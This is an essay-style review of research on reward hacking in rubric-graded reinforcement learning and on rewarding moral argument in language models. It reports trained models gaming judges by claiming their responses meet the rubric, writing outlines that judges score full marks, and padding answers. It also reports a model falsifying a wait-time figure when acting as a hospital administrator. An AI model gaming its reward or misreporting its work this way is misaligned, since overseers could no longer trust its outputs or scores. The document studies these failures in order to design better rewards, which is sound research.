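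| *Topical alignment*: accepts the general topic in place of the claim | 21.1% | The criterion asks whether smoking could explain the gap, but the comment says that lifestyle matters for the heart |
| Infers a claim that the response never makes | 17.9% | The comment says that people chose the pill, and the judge supplies the objection |
| Accepts a claim without the required support | 16.6% | The comment rejects the study but gives no reason |
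| *Concept substitution*: accepts a related but different concept | about 8% | The comment blames chance instead of confounding |
| Accepts fewer items than required | about 3% | The criterion asks for three possible confounders, but the comment gives one |

Topical alignment comes closest to rewarding hollow use, since the judge gives credit for mentioning the subject. In concept substitution, the response makes a definite claim, but the wrong one. A model rewarded for both could learn to write vaguely about bias without ever identifying the problem in a particular study.

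"Names a confounder and explains how it would produce the gap" is a better criterion than "mentions confounding", but the added length may not fix the problem, because a judge may check only the first half.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The proportions are approximate because GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

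### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. The trained model's responses were nearly three times as long. The comparison wasn't entirely neutral, because the panel had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That preference seems reasonable for medical advice, but it would tend to lower the trained model's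 ratings.

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which consisted mostly of *presence criteria*. A response satisfies these by containing something, whether or not it is true. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Bare mentions of a topic, like "mentions confounding", accounted for only 3.3% of the weight. About half was for specific assertions, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A model can learn to write such assertions without checking the rest of its response.

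During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate rose most for the easiest items, from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers and from 35.0% to 58.4% for topic mentions. For specific assertions, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that presence criteria caused the decline in quality. For a given prompt, responses that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The model seems to have written more of everything. Testing the cause would require shifting weight away from presence criteria and training again with the same judge. Each setting also had only one training run.

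### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten responses. Then they calculate how probable the same model finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

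with each log-probability averaged over the tokens in the response. It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model without the rubric is becoming more like the model with it.

The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop. Stopping at the gap's peak would have had a modest benefit. In the weak-judge medical runs, it would have lost 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with at most 1.8% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

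The gap can show only when a model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept improving even as the panel, which judged without the rubric, came to prefer the original model. If the rubric says "mentions confounding", a shrinking gap may only mean that the model now mentions confounding without being prompted.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

A model can also satisfy a judge by describing its own response. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preparing a model for rubric training. In the baseline, a small model first imitated responses from a larger one that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. The small model then trained against the rubric on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

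By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for claims of correctness or references to the rubric. When one prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model said that it had presented one, that its response was at least 7,000 words long, and that the response met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to a rival model's response that contained actual formulas.

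The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to require a quotation supporting each criterion about content. These instructions alone lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. A further check on the quotations lowered it to 0.404 by removing credit if the supporting text was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

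The rival model was prepared by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student generates its own responses and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The search flagged only 1.7% of the rival model's responses, and regrading those lowered its average only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop doesn't show that the stricter instructions are fair to honest responses, because the judge regraded so few of them.

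Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. In another baseline run, the teacher's prompt asked for a complete answer and didn't mention maximising the score, but the student learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362. A comment such as "Discuss confounding and its effect on the conclusion" would presumably pass the "mentions confounding" criterion in the same way.

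### Recall without precision

Presence criteria measure something close to *recall*, the share of the expected points that a response includes. They don't measure *precision*, the share of the response's points that belong there. If an expert raises two objections to a study and a model lists ten, including both of the expert's, the model has perfect recall and 20% precision.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when training judge models, which read two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. Rewarding only the pick left many bad critiques in place, since a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed in 34%. "Flawed" means too unlike a human's critique, so the figures may include some sound objections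 that the human didn't raise.

The researchers therefore also rewarded similarity to human critiques. The most accurate measure was recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting the points, which matched the labels on 94% of 49 hand-labelled examples. They still chose another measure for training, partly because recall tends to cause reward hacking, since adding another objection can raise recall and never lowers it.

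They used F1 instead, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and gave credit when it exceeded 0.5. The list of ten objections has an F1 of 0.33 and gets no credit. A critique that raises just one of the expert's two objections has an F1 of 0.67 and gets credit, but only if the choice was right. In their comparisons, this combined reward gave better results than rewarding the choice alone. The combined reward requires human critiques to compare against, so they trained another model to predict the credit where no human critique was available.

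### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, it's hard to tell which of a judge's biases the model has exploited, or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds known biases to a judge. Because the researchers know the bias, they can watch the biased reward diverge from the intended one and locate when the exploitation began. They compare biases by how easily a model discovers them and how much it can gain from them. They also explore using an AI agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training logs.

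To test for confounding, one could give a judge a hidden preference for the word and measure how soon the model finds it. I expect a preference for a single common word to be easy to discover. But a planted bias is cleaner than the overlapping biases of a real judge, so it is probably easier to detect.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, their method randomly ignores some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and scores every response to the same prompt on the rest. No single criterion is then certain to earn credit every time.

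They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on new prompts.

| | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

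Across all model sizes, the largest late gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better result than letting the dropout run continue, although finding the peak requires the more expensive judge. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

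Most settings were run only once. The exception was the dropout setting behind the 3-point medical gain. With that setting, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% under the full rubric, so the gain may be mostly luck. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so if one copy is dropped, the other still applies. If each criterion is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both copies are dropped only 25% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from an unlucky second run. In an earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

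Under either version, a response still earns credit for using the word "confounding" whenever the "mentions confounding" criterion is in force, and loses nothing when it isn't. In their analysis, Yang and colleagues find that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the average direction of the reward unchanged and only adds noise. They suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that the noise may slow down a model that relies on one criterion.

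### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a response that misses the crucial decision make up the points on easier items. The researchers tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

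They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if all of its criteria held. Naming an item now changed the reward by −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small effect is expected because, if the rest of a group has a 10% chance of holding, satisfying one more criterion earns on average a tenth of the group's weight.

Their full method, *protocol-level rubrics*, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and then planning tests. The model then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, and coverage is the score on more detailed checklists.

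| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Criteria summed, plus one on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary rubric training lost, leaving the model 17.3 points below where it started. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. A model trained to imitate a set of good responses scored 66.3 on appropriateness with similar coverage, but did worse on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. All results for trained models are averages over three runs.

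Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises how the criteria combine. The last row of the table suggests that both matter. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped almost as much as grouping. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it rewards nearly the same things that the physicians' criteria test.

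The criterion "mentions confounding" has to change even if it is grouped with others. If a comment identifies the smoking problem, explains it and rejects the study, but never uses the word "confounding", it loses the whole group's weight and would regain it just by adding that word.

### Where the trained model was better

Rubric training doesn't make responses worse everywhere. In the same study, two judges who saw no rubric compared the untrained model with the one trained on summed criteria. The percentages exclude ties and inconsistent decisions.

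| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though one judge was close to evenly split. They disagreed in science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the length.

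Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where naming an item raised the reward most. It also fell in science, where naming an item added no reward. The science criteria required things like derivations, which a response can't provide just by naming them, and the model seems to have gained reward by adding real but unrequested material. We can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the way the criteria are written, because there are only four domains and they differ in both rubrics and tasks.

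### Rewriting "mentions confounding"

A better criterion for the vitamin study would ask for the work that the word is supposed to stand for. The judge could answer three questions separately and quote the comment in support of each "yes":

> 1. Does the comment name a specific way in which people who chose the pill may differ from those who didn't?
> 2. Does it say how that difference could give pill takers fewer heart attacks even if the pill does nothing?
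> 3. Does it reject the study's conclusion for that reason?
>
> The comment doesn't have to use the word "confounding". Give no credit for using the word, for claiming to have considered confounding, or for advising others to consider it.

A program then checks that the quotations appear in the comment and gives credit only if all three answers are "yes". Having the program combine the answers should reduce missing conjuncts, the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, although the judge can still get an individual question wrong. The second question guards against topical alignment, since a general remark about lifestyle doesn't explain the gap. It also excludes differences that would produce the opposite gap. If pill takers were older, they would probably have more heart attacks, not fewer.

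| Comment | "Mentions confounding" | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Confounding is always important. Reject." | Met | Fails all three questions |
| "This review fully addresses confounding. Reject." | Met | Fails all three questions |
| "Problems may include confounding, chance, smoking and diet. Reject." | Met | Fails question 2 |
| "Pill takers may smoke less, which would lower their risk, but I accept the result." | Not met, if read literally | Fails question 3 |
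| "Pill takers may smoke less. That alone could explain the gap, so reject." | Not met, if read literally | Met |

The rubric for the lottery version of the study needs a matching criterion with a negative weight, which applies if the comment claims that such a difference explains the result. Without it, a model could learn to write "pill takers may smoke less" about every study without being penalized. As in the earlier specification, the penalty should apply to making the claim, not to using the word.

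The new criterion is a proposal that no training run has tested. A response that only names the concept fails it, but a model could still memorise the smoking argument and repeat it wherever people choose their own treatment. On the vitamin study, the judge would correctly give that argument full credit.

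## Rewarding moral argument instead of moral decisions

A judge model can compare two whole responses and pick the one that argues better, instead of marking each against a list of criteria. It should then prefer a comment explaining how smoking could produce the gap over one saying that confounding is always important, because an argument has to connect the facts to the verdict.

Ethics is a hard test of this idea. It has a rich vocabulary that a model can learn to produce ("duty", "dignity", "the greater good"), and trainers seldom have an answer key for moral decisions. An and Du had to take their answer key from another model. If rewarding good arguments also improved moral judgement, developers could train that judgement without first agreeing on the right answers.

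That would require models that argue better to also make better moral decisions, and the judge model to be able to recognise the better argument. Both would have to stay true while training changes how the arguments are written.

### A tournament of arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). A language model found 185 moral conflicts in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and encoded each one as logical statements. To rule out easy compromises, a solver program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the conflicts passed. The solver can't check whether the encoding is faithful to the novel or determine which duty matters more.

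The policy, a version of Gemma-4 with about 4 billion parameters, had to resolve each conflict under five ethical frameworks in turn: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair itself, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The judging instructions listed 15 aspects of a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the answer deals with likely objections, but only the overall preference affected the reward.

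These 56 judgements gave each answer an estimated strength *s*. The formula for the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* was

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + ν e^*s*ⱼ)

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With ν = 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The reward was *s* minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers in the group. The researchers didn't divide by the standard deviation, so they avoided the magnification that GRPO gives to small differences. They also applied the reward only to the visible answer, leaving out the thinking that the model wrote first.

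Nothing in the reward specified which action an answer should recommend.

### Can the judge recognise a good argument?

To check the judge, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated for quality. For about two-thirds of the pairs, it preferred the same argument whichever came first, and in 78.5% of those it chose the one that people had rated higher. Its accuracy was 55.0%, little better than chance, when the ratings were close, and 93.3% when they were far apart. A judge with 31 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, but left far fewer pairs undecided.

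So the small judge can recognise arguments that people clearly prefer. Those may not be the arguments most likely to lead to a good moral decision, since crowd workers can also fall for a confident tone.

The check also used only human-written arguments, and nobody rated the arguments that the policy wrote in training. On the human arguments, the judge's overall preference agreed most often with its preference on rhetoric, which suggested that it might reward persuasive style. On the policy's own answers, the overall preference correlated least with rhetoric (0.53) and most with dialectic (0.94), which is how well an argument helps to settle the issue and answers objections. The result on human arguments would therefore have been a poor guide to what training would reward.

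The judge and the policy were the same model, so training also changed the judge. It remained as accurate on pairs it could decide both before and after training. But the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference more often changed when the two items in a pair were swapped.

### More "must", less "because"

The policy saw every dilemma twice during training, so the researchers could compare its two answers. The second answers used "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for their greater length. Under four of the five frameworks, "because" became 22% to 29% less common. In an early answer to a dilemma about state execution, the policy wrote that a person has worth *because* they are a rational agent, while in a later one it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

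Of the stylistic features that changed, the use of "must" and "should" was most strongly linked to reward. The novels contributed little to these changes, since most of them appeared nearly as strongly in a second run that used machine-written dilemmas.

It would be a neat story if the policy had learned to fill its answers with the names of moral theories, but it didn't. Kantian vocabulary became less common under Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000. The reward had selected a manner of arguing that suited every framework, whereas An and Du's keyword reward paid for each framework's vocabulary directly. (Answers also grew by more than a third over training, so the number of Kantian words per answer may not have fallen at all.)

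The fault could still have come back in another form. "Must" should mark an obligation that the argument has established, and a policy that writes it more often while giving fewer reasons with "because" might be using the word without establishing any obligation. But an argument can contain reasons without the word "because", and nobody tested whether the use of "must" depended on the facts of the dilemma. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, so the answers hadn't simply become dogmatic.

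### Firmer verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the policy on three sets of problems it hadn't trained on. The last column gives the untrained model's results when its prompt included four worked examples chosen to demonstrate the behaviour being tested.

| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
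| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Takes the narrator's side whoever is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

The first row comes from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, each with a choice between two actions. Training more than halved the share of verdicts that depended on which action came first. This is an improvement, because the order is morally irrelevant. But a model can pass this test while ignoring everything that is relevant, just as a reviewer who accepts every study, like policy A, gives the same verdict in any order.

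This kind of consistency was also easy to achieve without training. Even four randomly chosen examples in the prompt cut order-dependent verdicts to 4.3%.

The next three rows use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the test, measures how far models go to protect the user's self-image. One of its measures, *moral sycophancy*, gives the model the same conflict from each side and counts how often it tells both narrators that they aren't in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgements. (In some quarrels neither person did anything wrong, so the ideal rate probably isn't zero.)

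Moral sycophancy is therefore also a test of consistency, despite the title *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The policy became more consistent when the options were swapped, but not when the narrators were swapped. Consistency across narrators is harder because the model has to work out what happened from a one-sided account. The training dilemmas also had no narrator looking for approval, so the policy had little opportunity to learn to resist one during the tournament.

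De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has said. That would explain why it accepted users' framing more often, but they haven't tested the explanation. It is also unclear how common the problem is. The policy scored its own replies for this row, and by its scores the problem increased but was rare. By the 31-billion-parameter judge's scores, it affected most replies, rising from 54.3% to 58.6%.

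### What the fables measure

The fall in fable accuracy is small but unlikely to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat it as evidence about moral judgement because the fable test is the only one of their three with clear right answers, though it is a slightly odd test of moral judgement.

In *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), the model reads one of 709 fables and picks its original moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised payment, and the wolf replies that she should be grateful to still have her head. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." The wrong options are designed to attract a careless reader. Some are the morals of other fables with similar animals, and one was written by a model given only the opening of the story.

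A model can do well on this test without any moral judgement of its own, since it only has to work out what the fable teaches. The lower score may mean that the model became worse at understanding what it reads. A third training run, which also applied the reward to the model's thinking, recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost, so some of the loss may come from how the researchers applied the reward.

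All three runs produced more order-consistent verdicts, but none reduced moral sycophancy. The study is good evidence that rewarding arguments can leave moral judgement no better, at least in a small model. But the researchers trained each version only once, at one model size, and always with the model as its own judge. They also had no comparison run that rewarded verdicts, so we can't tell whether rewarding decisions would have done more.

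### Lofty reasons

Larger models already produce impressive moral arguments without a tournament. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and scored them using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at the first stage want to avoid punishment, those at the fourth appeal to law and social order, and those at the fifth and sixth appeal to abstract principles.

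Judge models placed 86% of the responses at the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% of human reasoning. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged above Stage 5. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*, meaning the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to do it. Their most direct evidence is that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage.

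Despite those mismatches, the stage of the reasons and the choice of action were fairly strongly associated across all the models, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reasons were unrelated to the choice, the association should have been near zero.

It's also hard to say what makes a choice "low-stage". One of the six dilemmas is Kohlberg's own, in which Heinz can't afford a drug to save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their answers, and people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. A mismatch between the stage of a reason and the stage of a choice may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the model.

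The other dilemmas, including the trolley problem and an overcrowded lifeboat, are similarly familiar. The models' training data presumably includes many philosophy essays about these cases, and such essays appeal to principles. Models might respond quite differently to an unfamiliar quarrel between neighbours.

No human checked the stages either. Three judge models gave similar averages, but they could share a bias toward principled language. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity, since alignment training may reward the same kind of talk that Kohlberg's scale ranks highest. As a partial control, they point to a coding model that they say had less moral training and scored lower. But its published average is 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

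Because the study compares finished models, it can't show that training caused the pattern, as Kasat and colleagues concede. Their results fit the idea that models learn moral language more readily than moral judgement, but also fit a more mundane explanation, that models answer famous philosophy questions the way philosophers do.

### The case for the models

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that pessimism about models' moral reasoning is overdone. They respond to a different study, MoReBench, in which philosophers wrote rubrics for moral dilemmas and a judge model used them to mark models' answers. Good models missed a surprising number of the philosophers' points.

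Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task of writing the rubric. Rubrics by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68% to 72%. The models could evidently produce many considerations that their answers had omitted, though leaving some out of an essay can be good judgement.

The philosophers who wrote MoReBench's rubrics were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 and a second model judged 44% of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. With the new versions, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

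Some of that rise is expected when criteria are made more general. But after the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the test has stopped measuring the difference between them than that the small model reasons about ethics almost as well as GPT-5.4.

The rubric-writing result has a similar limit because it measures recall, not precision. Even a 3-billion-parameter model captured 81%. This is convincing evidence that models can name what matters in a dilemma, which is also what a word reward would teach them to do.

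Zhu and Lazar count four abilities as moral reasoning: noticing the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. They claim strong support for the first two and say the current rubric method can't properly test the fourth. Hollow use would show up in that fourth step, because a model could list every consideration a philosopher would and then recommend something that doesn't follow from them. Zhu and Lazar's reply therefore doesn't rule out the mismatches that Kasat and colleagues describe.

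### Does the reasoning change the choice?

A better test is to make a model reason and see whether its choice changes. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave small open models the same situation in two conversations, once as an observer asked which action was right and once as the person who had to act. In one scenario, a hospital administrator named Dana will keep her job only if the average emergency wait comes in below 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B said as an observer that Dana should enter 38, but when it was put in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

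Reblitz-Richardson then asked models to reason about what was at stake before acting. Compared with restating the situation within the same word limit, this cut the probability of the wrong action by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by about 8 in OLMo-3. This shows that the content of the reasoning made a difference, not just the extra text, and that moral reasoning can affect actions even in small models.

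However, adding one sentence that named the norm at stake to OLMo-3's restatement had about a third of the effect of the full reasoning. So naming a concept did affect the decision here, at least when someone else supplied the right name.

In most of these scenarios, the action that followed the rule was also the kinder one. To separate rule-following from kindness, Reblitz-Richardson used 264 cases, written by Claude and GPT models, in which waiting for a required approval would let someone come to harm. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of the cases without reasoning and in 25% after reasoning. OLMo-3 also moved towards the rule. The reasoning was connected to the choice, but it seems to have been based more on the written rule than on the rule's purpose. A judge of arguments might well approve of such reasoning, since "the policy requires approval" is a clear premise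 with an obvious conclusion.

Other evidence is less encouraging about reasoning in general. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found that the dialogue still diverged from the stated values when the models reasoned explicitly. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the study had no equal-length comparison and measured something different, so the two results don't directly conflict.

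Post-training clearly affects whether a model acts on its own judgement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained weights, but only Llama acted against its own judgement more often (by 2.8 percentage points) when it had an incentive to. The two training recipes differ in too many ways to say what caused this, and nobody has shown that a reward for moral argument was involved.

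### Rewarding moral language

Training can raise scores for moral argument. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for satisfying MoReBench's original rubrics, and its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.67. They measured the improvement with the same kind of rubric score, so the result doesn't show whether the model's decisions got better.

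They also looked closely at six answers, from models trained in three different ways, to a dilemma about whether a fashion blogger should praise a bad dress to keep a brand's favour. All six described the situation, listed the pros and cons, and advised an honest but constructive review along with a private word to the brand. That's sensible advice, and six good advisers might all give it. But the same template would fit almost any conflict between honesty and advantage, and one dilemma can't show whether the models would notice when it didn't fit.

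Rewards for moral language may also affect how models describe themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves as 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. This gap may come from training that rewards models for expressing good values but not for acting on them, or from models' tendency to agree with flattering descriptions of themselves. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

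Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, similarly suggests that rewarding moral reasoning teaches small models to talk morally rather than behave morally. Singh calls this the *articulacy-commitment gap* and suggests that larger models may show less of it. The reward in the study was the points a model earned in a cooperation game plus a judge model's score for its moral reasoning. The evidence for the gap is that the judge's scores barely varied for a model with 2 billion parameters (a standard deviation of 0.01) and varied more for models with 9 and 27 billion.

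This idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A score that hardly varies does little to reinforce either good behaviour or moral language. Nobody had checked the judge against human moral judgements, so where its scores did vary, they may have reflected how moral the reasoning sounded.

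## Rewarding decisions and test results

The main remedy for hollow use is to score the model's decision without showing the scorer the language around it, so that impressive wording can't affect the reward. This takes five steps.

1. Choose a decision that turns on the concept. The verdict on a study turns on confounding only if the studies have no other serious faults. Otherwise the model can earn credit by rejecting a study for bad record-keeping.
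2. Make the decision checkable without the vocabulary. The model can end with "accept" or "reject" in a fixed place, where a program compares it with a key that epidemiologists have agreed on.
3. Attack the checker before training starts.
4. Reward the decision, and balance the cases so that no constant answer does well. With 60% sound studies, a model that accepts everything earns 0.6 per study. With equal numbers it earns 0.5.
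5. Drop the word reward, or pay for the word only when it is true.

Attacking the checker is the step trainers are most likely to skip. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing*, which means feeding the checker many odd inputs to find wrong answers that pass. It discusses, for example, a code checker that accepts printed output as evidence that a program works. A checker that searches the whole comment for "reject" would have a similar bug, because it would give credit for "I see no reason to reject this study. Accept."

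### Four designs compared

Three policies from the earlier calculations are useful here. Policy A always writes "confounding" and accepts every study. Policy B checks each study for confounding and, only when it finds it, writes the word and rejects the study. Policy C judges studies as accurately as B but always writes the word.

The comparison also needs a policy that is right for a bad reason. Policy D looks for the phrase "chose to". If it finds the phrase, it writes "confounding" and rejects the study. Otherwise it accepts the study. Suppose this method is as accurate as B's check, so D also judges 80% of the studies of each kind correctly.

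| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right verdict, with a small bonus for a true use of the word | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Right verdict and right follow-up | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Improvement in a reader's decisions | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The verdict reward requires the fewest resources and is the hardest to game through wording. It ranks A last, but it can't distinguish B from C or D.

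The earlier bonus rewarded any use of the word with a right verdict, which favoured C. Under the stricter rule in the table, the model gains 0.1 for using the word if the study is confounded and the verdict is right, and loses 0.1 for using it if the study is sound. B and C then get the same bonuses, but C is penalised far more often. Any penalty above zero puts B ahead of C, as long as it isn't so large that B would do better to avoid the word. As before, somebody has to label which studies are confounded.

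For the follow-up reward, the trainers ask which variable to adjust for, and give credit only if both the verdict and this choice are right. Suppose B and C can name the variable whenever they spot a confounded study. D doesn't know what the problem is, so it picks at random from three options, which are smoking, blood pressure and everything on record. It is right a third of the time on those studies and scores slightly below A, which always accepts and adjusts for nothing. A program can still check the answers because the follow-up is multiple choice.

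The reader reward goes further. A second model sees only the comment on the vitamin study, and then decides four new cases:

- People choose to drink a herbal tea, and the tea drinkers exercise more.
- A hospital with many deaths takes the sickest patients.
- A lottery assigns a pill, and people choose its flavour.
- A lottery assigns the tea.

Suppose the reader accepts all four without help and so is right about the two lotteries. A good comment from B explains that pill takers may smoke less, which could produce the gap. A capable reader might apply that idea to the tea drinkers and the hospital patients and get all four cases right, an improvement of 0.5. D's comment, "People chose the pill, so this is confounded", leads the reader to reject the tea study correctly and the flavour study wrongly, so there is no improvement. If C's comment only adds the word to a verdict, it doesn't help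 either.

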